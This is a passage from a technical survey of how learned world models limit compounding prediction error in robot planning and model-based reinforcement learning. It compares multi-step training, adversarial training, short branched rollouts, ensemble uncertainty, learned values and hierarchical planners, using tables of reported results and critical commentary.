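Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, replace the H functions with a single network called a Variable-length Latent World Model. It receives the current latent state and a list of k actions, and predicts the latent state after the last one. Each action is a separate item in the network's input sequence, so the list can have any length up to a maximum. The training loss is

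average of ‖g(zₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) − zₜ₊ₖ‖²

with a new random k for each example.

Long jumps are hard to learn from the start, so training begins with k = 1 and adds longer jumps in stages, up to five blocks of five actions. In block-pushing and TwoRoom, staged training worked at least as well as training on all lengths at once, with gains of up to six percentage points. On Cube, it lowered success by six to eight points at medium distances.

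Du and colleagues tried dividing the five blocks of a plan into jumps of a fixed length, jumps of random length, and long jumps followed by short ones. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over goals 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps ahead in the recordings.

| Model and planner | Block-pushing | Cube | TwoRoom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, one block at a time | 39.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 48.2 |
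| Jumps of three blocks | 36.0 | 54.0 | 73.5 | 54.5 |
| Jumps of five blocks | 41.5 | 52.5 | 70.5 | 54.8 |
| Random lengths | 38.5 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Long to short, at most three | 46.5 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 57.3 |
| Long to short, at most five | 36.0 | 50.5 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| Best planner for each task and distance | 46.5 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

The paper's main reported improvement, 13%, comes from the last row, which nobody could achieve without knowing the results in advance. Each planner alone improves on LeWorldModel by 6 to 9 percentage points overall, mostly because of TwoRoom. In block-pushing, three of the five planners do worse than LeWorldModel.

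The Cube results may be weak evidence about planning. Zhang and colleagues found that random actions solved 42% of Cube problems with goals 25 steps away. In Du and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel solved between 42% and 46% at the three longer distances. The protocols differ, but LeWorldModel's rates could be close to chance.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from less compounding error. Every plan covers only five blocks, so even LeWorldModel feeds its predictions back just four times before it replans. Predicting all five blocks in a single jump avoids feedback, yet it doesn't give the best planning results. Training on longer jumps also changed the encoder, and better features may account for part of the improvement. In block-pushing, a simple readout of the block's angle from the latent state had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, up from 0.88.

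The test also limits the robot to 50 actions, even when the goal is 100 steps away in the recording, so some failures on distant goals may result from this limit rather than from the model.

### Generating a whole segment

*Diffusion models* generate data by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. In planning, they can generate a segment of a trajectory by refining all its states together, so an early state can still change to fit a later one. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this greatly reduces compounding error.

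Long segments take a lot of computation, so segments are usually much shorter than the task. An agent that steers the model towards segments with high total reward can therefore miss rewards that come after the segment ends. Foffano and colleagues give an example with three-step segments. Steering by reward favours a path with a higher reward within the three steps over one that leads to a reward of 10 just after them.

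Their solution steers by the *advantage* of each action, which is its value minus the average value of acting from that state under the current policy. Values include later rewards, so in the example the advantage of the first path's opening action is −7, and steering favours the path to the reward of 10. On four simulated control tasks, this method earned more reward than other diffusion methods and methods without a model, in some cases twice as much. These comparisons test how to steer a diffusion model and don't measure how much less its errors compound than those of a one-step model. Predicting beyond the end of a segment also means starting a new segment from a predicted state, so errors can still pass from one segment to the next.

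### When one-step training is better

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when multi-step training pays off for stable linear systems with random noise. The paper extends results that the group published in 2025. It compares three ways to predict H steps:

- a one-step model with one-step training
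- the same model with a rollout loss
- H direct predictors, one for each number of steps

If the model observes the full state, one-step training is the most accurate with a lot of data, followed by the rollout loss and then the direct predictors. All three converge to the correct predictions, with squared error falling in proportion to 1/N for N data points. But the direct predictors have more parameters to estimate as H grows. A rollout loss uses the right model but compares its predictions with states disturbed by several rounds of random noise, which makes the estimate less precise.

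The order reverses when the model's input contains only part of the state but is treated as the whole. For example, suppose the true state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, apart from random disturbances, and a sensor adds noise with the same variance as the state. Half of the variance in each reading is then noise. The best prediction for the next reading is 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 times the current one, and the best prediction for the reading after that is 0.81 × ½ = 0.405 times the current one.

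| Training method | Factor for one step | Factor for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| One-step training | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rollout loss over two steps | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Direct predictors | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The one-step model learns the right factor for one step, 0.45, but its rollout applies the correction for noise twice, so its two-step factor is too small, at about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45). More data doesn't fix this. Training with the rollout loss gives a compromise factor that is wrong at both steps but has a smaller total error.

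Missing information can also make a one-step model predict that deviations fade too slowly. In one system with two state variables, Somalwar and colleagues trained the model on noisy measurements of only the first. The true system has an eigenvalue of 0.9, but the model trained on one-step predictions multiplies a deviation by about 0.99 at each step. After 100 steps, it predicts that 37% of the deviation remains, while almost all of it has disappeared in the real system.

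These differences also appear in control. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, with full observation and a long enough planning horizon, one-step training gives a control cost at least as close to optimal as training with a rollout loss, up to a term that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. In one partly observed system, only the direct predictors produced a controller that kept it stable. In a nonlinear example with 300 data points, the methods ranked in the same order by prediction error as in the linear theory, both with and without full observation.

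Robots with cameras usually observe only part of the state, which favours multi-step training. However, the predictors in this analysis use only the latest observation. A model that also receives earlier frames can estimate speeds and average out noise, so one-step training may hurt its accuracy less. The theory also assumes random actions, whereas a planner chooses actions by comparing the model's predictions.

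### Training on plans and worst cases

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied gradient-based planning. They define the *model-simulator gap* as

(squared distance to the goal after carrying out the plan) − (squared distance that the model predicts)

Both distances are in latent space, and a large positive gap means the model overestimates how well the plan works. With DINO-WM in a simple maze, the gap grew as gradient-based planning went on. With CEM, the gap was almost zero. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that longer CEM searches did no harm in a maze. On Wall, however, they found that CEM also exploits the model.

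Agrawal and colleagues suggested two possible causes and tested a remedy for each. Gradient steps may lead to latent states unlike any in the training data, or the predicted cost may have many poor local minima.

The first, *Online World Modeling*, trains on the planner's own proposals.

1. Take the first and last states of a recorded trajectory as start and goal.
2. Find a plan with the gradient-based planner.
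3. Carry out the plan in the simulator and encode the states it actually reaches.
4. Add this trajectory to the data, continue one-step training, and repeat.

Unlike Data as Demonstrator, this method gives the model true targets, because the simulator shows what the planned actions really do. It therefore needs a simulator or a robot that can safely try bad plans.

The second, *Adversarial World Modeling*, uses only the recordings. For each recorded step, it looks for small changes to the latent state and the action that make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. The model then trains to predict the original next state despite these changes:

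minimize over models: average of the maximum over δ_z and δ_a of ‖f(zₜ + δ_z, aₜ + δ_a) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Each entry of the changes δ_z and δ_a must stay within a fixed limit. Finding the worst changes exactly would be slow, so Agrawal and colleagues take one step in the direction that most increases the error and clip any entry that exceeds the limit.

The table gives success rates in percent, with replanning.

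| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-pushing | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training also helped the gradient planner match CEM at arranging a rope and come within one point of it at pushing loose grains, where the score measures how closely the material matches its target shape. The gradient planner needs about a tenth of CEM's computing time. In another test, the planner had to find body movements leading to a pose in a first-person video, and each action consisted of 48 numbers. Adversarial training reduced the error over longer horizons, and CEM did worst over the longest one.

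Online training helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues found that it did not shrink the model-simulator gap or make the predicted cost much smoother, while adversarial training did both. They conclude that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient-based planning work, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one way of collecting data on three tasks. They measured the gap in the maze, where online training raised success by 20 points without reducing the gap, so the gap doesn't fully explain success. Online training may also have had limited benefit because each round removes the errors that the last plans exploited, and the planner then finds others.

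Adversarial training covers all states near the recordings, whether or not the current planner would visit them. It trains the model to respond less to small changes, which lowers L in the recursion for compounding error in these regions. But some small changes matter, as at the door frame, and a planner can't choose precise movements using a model that ignores small changes in the action. Agrawal and colleagues report that success can fall if the allowed changes are too large.

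### Rounding to discrete codes

Some models limit the possible latent states, for example by requiring every entry to be 0 or 1. The model can then round its output after each step, so (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) becomes (0, 1, 0). If every entry is within 0.5 of its correct value, rounding removes the error before the next step and prevents it from compounding. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Agostinelli and Soltani on learning discrete world models of this kind for heuristic search, which includes shortest-path algorithms guided by an estimate of the remaining distance.

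Exact codes also help such a search because it needs to recognize when two routes lead to the same state. Two rollouts that reach the same state can differ slightly in every entry of a continuous latent vector, but their codes are identical after correct rounding.

An entry that rounds the wrong way does more damage, because its error grows to a full 1 and the new code may represent a very different state or none. If the chance of this is 0.1% per step, a 20-step rollout is exactly right 98% of the time, but a 1,000-step rollout only 37% of the time.

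Rounding suits puzzles, which have separate states, better than robots that move continuously. Suppose a code can represent positions only at 10-centimetre intervals. If a robot moves 4 centimetres per step, the model rounds each predicted position back to the starting point. After 20 steps the prediction is off by 80 centimetres, even though the model predicted each 4-centimetre move correctly before rounding. A finer code reduces the problem but gives the model more entries to predict correctly. Rounding also blocks gradient-based planning, because a small change in the action usually leaves the rounded code unchanged.

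### State-affine transitions

Zhang and colleagues, whose rollout loss made LeWorldModel worse, designed a different transition model that benefits from it. They start from an exact equation for the rollout error. Let δₜ = ẑₜ − zₜ be the error after t steps, and εₜ the new one-step error. Then

δₜ = Jₜ δₜ₋₁ + rₜ + εₜ

Here Jₜ is the *Jacobian*, a matrix that describes how a small change in the latent state affects the prediction, and rₜ is the part of the effect that a matrix can't capture. In most networks both depend on the latent state, so the same mistake may grow at some latent states and shrink at others.

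In their model, called SALT, the prediction is an *affine* function of the latent state, meaning a matrix times the state plus a vector:

f(z, a) = A(a)z + b(a)

The matrix and the vector depend on the action but not on the state, so an error δ becomes exactly A(a)δ, and rₜ is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a differentiable model has the same Jacobian in every state only if it is affine.

Most motion isn't affine in ordinary coordinates, but the encoder can get around this restriction by mapping observations to coordinates in which it is. For example, without its noise, the nonlinear system of Somalwar and colleagues updates p to 0.9p and q to 0.9(q − p²) at each step. If p² is added as a third variable, it becomes 0.81p², and all three updates are linear. SALT trains its encoder together with the transition, so it can learn such features from images.

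| Model | TwoRoom | Reacher | Block-pushing | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, one-step training | 90.7 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 67.3 |
| SALT, rollout loss | 98.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

SALT averaged 92.7%, ten points more than LeWorldModel, although its one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times as large. It also planned three times as fast, because its transition model has 0.7 million parameters, compared with LeWorldModel's 11.6 million. With the same affine form but one-step training, SALT averaged only 84.4%, less than two points above LeWorldModel.

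In block-pushing, SALT's rollout error grew by a factor of 6.3 over 20 steps, compared with 12.8 for LeWorldModel. SALT's error still grew because SALT limits only the part of the matrix that all actions share, so the part that depends on the action can magnify errors. For the first four steps, SALT's error was larger than LeWorldModel's. When plans covered 20 blocks of actions with no new observation, SALT beat LeWorldModel by 4 to 17 points, depending on the task.

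On Cube, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the tested range, so slower error growth doesn't explain SALT's large gain. To see how attempts failed, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted cost at the end of one search with the predicted cost at the start of the next, after the robot had carried out the plan. In 23.3% of LeWorldModel's episodes and 2.0% of SALT's, the attempt failed and the predicted cost jumped to more than five times its earlier value. Such a jump suggests that the search had chosen a plan whose predicted cost was too low. SALT's main advantage on this task may therefore be that its simpler transition gives the planner fewer errors to exploit.

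## Limiting how far the planner trusts the model

Even a well-trained model makes some errors. An agent can limit their effect by relying on the model only where its predictions are likely to be accurate, and using real observations or other estimates elsewhere.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO). Like Dyna, it learns from simulated transitions. Many earlier methods started each simulation at the beginning of the task, so a task of 1,000 steps needed rollouts of 1,000 steps. MBPO's rollouts can be shorter than the task.

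1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits.
2. It trains the model on these recordings.
3. It picks stored states at random and runs the model for k steps from each, using its current policy to choose actions.
4. It trains the policy on the simulated transitions, and repeats.

Janner and colleagues call these *branched rollouts* because each one branches off a real trajectory. A five-step rollout from step 900 of a recording gives the agent practice near the end of the task, and errors can grow for only five steps.

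Their return bound shows what the choice of k involves. Let ε_m be the model's error under the current policy, measured as the average share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the current policy and the older one that collected the data, measured in the same way over actions. The branched return is what an agent would earn by following the old policy in the real environment and then the current policy in the model for k steps. In slightly rearranged form, the bound is

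real return ≥ branched return − 2r_max/(1 − γ) · [γᵏ·ε_π/(1 − γ) + k·ε_m]

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The first term in the brackets shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts depend less on what the old policy did. The second term grows because model errors add up. One more step lowers the first term by γᵏ·ε_π and raises the second by ε_m, so a longer rollout improves the bound as long as γᵏ·ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, 11 steps if it is 90% of ε_π, and zero if the two are equal.

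An earlier version of the bound used only the model's error on the old policy's data and assumed that a change of policy could add 2ε_π to it. Each extra step then adds at least twice as much to the error penalty as it removes, so the best length is always zero and the agent should never use the model. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how much the error rises when the policy changes. The rise was smaller for models with more training data, which can justify some use of the model, but the bound is still much too loose to set k in practice. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the penalty at the best length is about 1,690, although no policy's return can exceed 100.

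On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as the same learning algorithm without a model did after 3 million. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping them at a single step retained much of the benefit. The Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these produced worse policies than short ones did, so compounding error can't explain why longer rollouts added so little.

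Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little. On Hopper, the model's predicted returns for a trained policy closely tracked the real ones, and across all the tasks the predictions tended to be too low.

These results are from 2019, but the method is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes practical versions that train on 5 to 20 times as many simulated transitions as real ones and keep the real ones to guard against model bias. For agents that can't collect new data, short rollouts can end at states whose values haven't been trained, a risk that Sims and colleagues found.

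### Letting uncertainty set the length

MBPO uses the same rollout length everywhere, although a model may be accurate on open floor and poor near a door. To estimate where its model is reliable, an agent can train an *ensemble*, a set of models that learn from different random samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. PETS, a planner from 2018, made ensembles popular by scoring each action sequence with rollouts through different members. MBPO has an ensemble of seven and picks a member at random for each step, but it doesn't use their disagreement to decide when to end a rollout.

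*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, a method that ends a rollout as soon as the disagreement passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the agent starts many rollouts from real states and finds the level of disagreement that 95% of them stay below on their first step. It averages this level over the training so far and multiplies the average by a factor the designer chooses. No rollout may exceed ten steps.

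In 2024, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, especially Ant and a simulated humanoid. A loose threshold made training unstable, as expected, but so did a very strict one. The researchers suspect that a strict threshold leaves only rollouts that resemble one another, so the value networks overfit to them.

A limit on each step doesn't limit the total error. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, Infoprop, that tracks both. At every step, it calculates how uncertain the real next state would still be, given the state the model produced, and adds this uncertainty to a running total. The rollout ends if the uncertainty at any step is higher than for 99% of the recorded transitions, or if the total passes a second limit.

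Infoprop also corrects a fault in the usual way of running an ensemble. A rollout that picks a random member at each step treats disagreement between the members as real motion. Infoprop estimates how much of the variation comes from this disagreement and removes it. For example, suppose chance moves a robot by about 1 centimetre per step, and the members' average predictions differ by about 2 centimetres. The usual rollout then has a combined spread of 2.2 centimetres per step. If steps are independent, its spread after 25 steps is 11 centimetres, while the real robot's is 5.

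On Hopper, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real data for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11 steps. Infoprop did at least as well as MACURA on several tasks and much better than MBPO. But training was unstable on the humanoid, probably because the value networks overfitted, and on Ant the rollouts got shorter as training went on. As with MBPO's 200-step rollouts, more accurate simulation didn't always lead to a better policy.

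The method also assumes that the ensemble has no systematic bias, so that its average prediction is right. If every member left out friction, as DreamerV3 seemed to do in the walking test, their predictions could all agree and the rollout would continue despite the error.

### What replanning corrects

Replanning also limits how far a planner relies on its model. In the recursion for compounding error, with L = 1.1 and a one-step error of 0.01, the error after 50 steps is at most 11.6. If the robot observes its true state every five steps, its predicted position is off by at most about 0.06 when the next observation arrives. But the planner still chooses between plans by their predicted endings, and a 50-step forecast is as unreliable as before.

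Replanning from new observations may not correct an error that recurs in every plan. Suppose each action moves the robot twice as far as the model predicts, and the goal is 1 metre away. The robot carries out a plan to move 1 metre, travels 2, and stops 1 metre beyond the goal. The next plan takes it back to where it started, and the cycle repeats. If it carries out only the first half of each plan, it lands on the goal. Replanning more often helps in this case, but it wouldn't if every plan went through the same nonexistent gap in a wall.

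Replanning also can't make up for rollouts that are too short to reach the goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, which took an expert 16 to 53 steps each. The table shows success rates for a planner that saw only the first image and for one that replanned after every step.

| Rollout length | First image only | With replanning |
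|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The longer rollouts used six times as much computation. With the same computing budget as the five-step planner, the 30-step planner with replanning still succeeded 47% of the time.

To measure the effect of prediction error, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. With five-step rollouts, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, so better prediction would have made almost no difference at that distance. The weakness is that the planner scores plans by their distance to the target. A gripper may first have to move away from an object to get into position, and a short rollout shows only the part of the plan in which the distance grows. Jiang and colleagues showed that short horizons can protect a planner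 from chance errors in its model, but short horizons need targets that can be reached within them. When an expert demonstration supplied targets five steps ahead, success rose from 30% to 76%. Planners with several layers try to produce such targets themselves.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Replanning assumes that the robot can still reach the goal after a mistake. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that can cross a patch of ice or go around it. Crossing takes 10 time steps if the ice holds, but half the time the robot falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Trying to cross therefore takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, compared with 20 for the detour.

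A planner of the LeWorldModel type chooses to cross the ice. Its model is trained to minimize squared error, so it predicts the average of crossing safely and falling, a state that never occurs and doesn't show the danger. The planner also scores states by their latent distance to the goal, so a robot stuck near the goal scores better than one halfway round the detour.

Chowdhury and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and make three additions. A small network generates eight possible futures for each plan. Another network estimates the number of steps to the goal, and its estimate can differ between the two directions of travel because an agent may, for example, fall into a hole in one step and be unable to climb out. The planner may also prepare two continuations and choose between them based on the expected observation.

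The planner was tested in the two rooms with ice, with a cracked floor at one of the doors, and with two versions of a robot arm that can break. With the hazards off, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time using a single predicted future. With the hazards on, its average success rate was 70% with one future and 91% with eight. Giving the single-future planner over 20 times as many candidate plans hardly helped except on the ice, where success rose by ten percentage points. With eight futures and no alternative continuations, success fell from 89% to 61% when the estimate had to be the same in both directions of travel.

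The method did poorly when the planner struggled even without the risk. In a task of pushing a block around a pit, it succeeded only 13.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for LeWorldModel's standard planner, which pushed the block straight across. The method also needs recordings of robots falling or breaking, which are expensive to collect with real machines.

### Scoring a step that never happens

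Frequent replanning can itself cause errors, even when the model's predictions are correct. Suppose the goal is 1 metre away, and the robot plans ten steps ahead but carries out only five before planning again. If the planner scores only the robot's position at step ten, a plan that drives away from the goal for four steps and returns to it over the next six has a predicted cost of zero, the same as a direct route. A robot following this plan is 2.5 metres from the goal after five steps, when it makes a new plan that may delay its arrival again.

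Vesessook and Yang studied this mismatch in LeWorldModel-type models in their ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*. When they scored plans at the last step the robot would carry out, planning worked again on block-pushing and the two-room task, so scoring the wrong step can make a usable model look bad. Adding up the cost over all the steps, which rewards plans that arrive early, fixed much of the problem across a broader set of standard tasks.

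However, scoring an earlier step makes the planner more short-sighted. In the two rooms, a planner that scores step five leaves the robot at the wall again. Vesessook and Yang included a version of the task with a distant door. The best planner that relied on a single latent cost, with or without a learned value, succeeded 26.5% of the time in that version. A planner that chose a waypoint and then used a local controller to reach it succeeded between 78.8% and 92.7% of the time. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well, so the world model may account for only part of this success.

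### A learned value at the end of the rollout

Instead of simulating all the way to the goal, a planner can estimate the reward still to come after a short rollout. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use this score for a rollout of H steps:

score = Σ γʰ·r̂ₕ + γᴴ·Q(ẑ_H, a_H), with the sum from h = 0 to H − 1

Here r̂ₕ is the predicted reward at step h, and Q is a network that estimates the discounted reward from the last predicted state onwards. The agent trains Q by bootstrapping from stored transitions, and a separate policy network picks the next action. The agent trains five value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates as the target to reduce bias.

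An accurate value estimate solves the problem of the two rooms. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the planner simulates five steps. A plan that ends at the wall leaves nine steps to the goal, so its final state has a value of 0.9⁸ = 0.43. A plan that ends at the door leaves five, so its final state has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The planner therefore chooses the door without simulating the rest of the route.

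The value network has errors too. If it overestimates the value of the position at the wall by 0.23 or more, the planner chooses the wall again. In longer tasks, the discount hardly reduces such errors. With γ = 0.99 and a five-step rollout, 95% of the error in Q remains in the score. The planner avoids compounding error in the later steps but depends on a bootstrapped value.

In 2023, TD-MPC2 outperformed the leading alternatives across 104 simulated control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that TD-MPC2's value estimates were persistently too high in complex locomotion tasks, such as those with humanoid robots. Search then favours the states that the networks overrate most. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) identified another cause of inaccuracy. Q estimates how well the policy network would do from the last state, but the planner usually does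 better than that network.

The estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value networks on episodes from a much stronger policy controlling a simulated running dog. Networks trained without a planner greatly underestimated that policy's returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. The errors were much smaller when a planner had collected the training data, probably because its random samples had covered more of the good actions. Another method, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), lowers the value at the end of a rollout when the estimates from several value networks diverge.

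### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The same kind of penalty can apply to the world model. MOPO, a 2020 method for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings, subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward at each simulated step. MOReL, from the same year, ends the simulation with a large penalty when the models in its ensemble disagree by more than a threshold.

To keep the example simple, the planner applies the penalty once to each plan's total. In the two rooms, the robot can drive straight at the goal in six steps or go through the door in ten. With γ = 0.9, arriving after six steps is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and arriving after ten is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Suppose two of three models miss the wall and one predicts a collision. The penalty is half the standard deviation of their estimates.

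| Plan | Three estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.59, 0.59, 0 | 0.394 | 0.278 | 0.254 |
| Through the door | 0.387, 0.387, 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 | 0.387 |

If the planner ranks paths by their average predicted value, the robot drives into the wall, because only one of the three models predicts the collision. Adding a penalty for disagreement among the models makes the planner choose the door instead.

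If the third model also misses the wall, the direct plan has an average of 0.59 and a standard deviation of zero. The penalty is then zero at any weight, and the robot hits the wall. Like the distance networks used for maps, the members of an ensemble can share mistakes, and measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal them. For example, networks that learn from enough crossings of the ice by minimizing squared error will all predict the same average of crossing and falling.

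The faulty recordings from the Wall task could give every member of the ensemble the same error. In Tian and colleagues' tests on that task, penalizing disagreement between members helped, but correcting the data helped much more.

A driving experiment suggests that ensembles can also miss obstacles that fade from a world model's predictions. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a simple classifier to detect obstacles from a world model's latent state in the CARLA driving simulator. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 on states that included the current camera image and 0.71 after 15 steps of rollout, so the model was gradually losing the obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, and the car avoided none of them unless it received their coordinates directly. The evidence comes from one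 training run, and disagreement could still help detect other errors.

Even when penalties work, they discourage an agent that can still collect data from visiting the unfamiliar states it needs to see to improve its model. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues give this as a reason to shorten uncertain rollouts instead. Given Sims and colleagues' finding about untrained values, the success of penalties on fixed recordings is also weak evidence that they detect model error.

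Some planners keep the search near familiar behaviour without measuring uncertainty. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds a second measure of whether the plan reaches the goal, then adjusts the chosen actions to stay within limits. Novelty checks and action limits had mixed results in Tian and colleagues' tests, so methods like this need testing on each task.

Alrasheed and colleagues restricted the search more tightly. They had a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions, propose eight action sequences, then used the world model to pick the one predicted to come closest to a nearby target. Success across the 16 tasks rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, choosing with the world model gave 82% of the gain from choosing among the same proposals with the true simulator, and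 success stopped improving beyond 16 proposals. The targets again came from expert demonstrations. For new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the policy proposed no good actions.

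## Planning at more than one time scale

In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, expert demonstrations supplied the nearby targets that made short rollouts useful. A hierarchical planner produces its own targets, called *subgoals*. It chooses a few subgoals on the way to the goal using a coarse world model, which predicts many steps ahead in one jump. It then uses an ordinary, fine-grained model to find the actions that lead to the next subgoal.

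Planning coarse moves first, and then the small steps within each, makes the search much smaller. A robot with eight directions to choose from at each step has about a billion possible ten-step plans. If it first chooses two coarse moves from eight options each, and then plans five small steps for each move, it has to compare only 64 coarse plans and two sets of about 33,000 fine ones.

The coarse model also takes its own output as input fewer times, but each jump is less precise. Suppose errors grow by 10% per step and the fine model has a one-step error of 0.01, so that its error after 50 steps is at most 11.6. A coarse model with ten-step jumps makes only five predictions. If each jump magnifies earlier errors as much as ten small steps would, by a factor of about 2.6, and adds a new error of at most E, the limit after five jumps is

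E(1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³ + 2.6⁴) ≈ 73E

This is lower than 11.6 only if E is below about 0.16, which is also the limit on the fine model's error after ten steps. So in this example, the coarse model has the lower limit only if one jump is more accurate than ten small steps in a row.

A coarse prediction can also set a subgoal that the robot can't reach, such as a point inside the wall. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls such a subgoal "a model-induced fiction" and warns that a hierarchy makes false plans worse unless its coarse predictions match what happens when the robot acts.

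### Two models and a macro-action

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) adds a coarse level to three existing world models: V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and PLDM (a small model for mazes). Its method, HWM, trains the fine model as usual and trains the coarse model on *waypoints*, moments picked from a recording. For the robot arm, each training example is a segment of up to four seconds with a waypoint at each end and one at a random moment in between.

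An *action encoder* compresses all the actions between two waypoints into a short vector, the *macro-action*. The coarse model takes the current latent state and the macro-action and learns to predict the latent state at the next waypoint. The planner searches twice in each planning cycle.

1. Search for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal.
2. Take the first state that the coarse model predicts along this sequence as the subgoal.
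3. Search with the fine model for ordinary actions that lead to the subgoal.

Both models use the same encoder, so the fine planner can use a state the coarse model predicted directly as its goal. On the robot arm, HWM replans at both levels after every action.

The form of the macro-action affects how well the planner performs. Zhang and colleagues' planner solved 83% of the hardest mazes with learned macro-actions, but 37% when they joined the ordinary actions into one long list, which gave the planner too many numbers to search over. On the robot arm, plans matched expert movements less well when they described each segment by the gripper's net movement. Net movement omits detours, so lifting a cup over an obstacle looks the same as pushing it straight through.

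A macro-action can also contain too much detail. With very few numbers per macro-action, the coarse planner couldn't represent a valid plan. With many, it found valid plans, but the fine planner couldn't reach the subgoals because the path to them itself required a detour. Four numbers worked best on the arm.

### Where the coarse model predicts better

Zhang and colleagues compared the two models without any search by running both on robot recordings held out from training. To predict two seconds ahead, the fine model took up to 16 steps and the coarse model took one. The fine model was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds onwards. This is the trade-off that the recursion describes, and it supports the division of labour in HWM, where the fine model only has to predict as far as the next subgoal.

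The table shows how often each planner succeeded.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Franka robot arm, cup | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Franka robot arm, box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Franka robot arm, drawer | 10 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Block-pushing, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Hardest mazes | 44% | 83% |

The robot experiments included fewer independent tests than attempts. Each object had ten pairs of start and goal, with five attempts per pair, and the five attempts usually all succeeded or all failed. The cup result is therefore closer to seven successes in ten than to 35 in 50. Even so, a change from no successes to 70% is unlikely to be due to chance.

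The paper doesn't state the number of attempts for block-pushing or for the mazes, which used 20 layouts not in the training data. The maze gain is also uncertain because, in a separate comparison of model sizes, the single-level planner solved 63% of the hardest mazes instead of 44%, which would reduce the gain from 39 percentage points to 20. The same comparison shows that the gains don't come from more parameters, since a single-level DINO-WM with 98 million parameters did no better at block-pushing than one with 44 million.

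### Why the single-level planner failed

Compounding error does not explain most of the improvement on the robot arm. As in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, the planner scored plans by their distance to the goal, and its six-step rollouts were too short to show that a detour would end closer to the goal. The goal image shows the cup and the gripper in their final positions, so a plan that moves the gripper straight there without the cup scores better than one that fetches the cup first.

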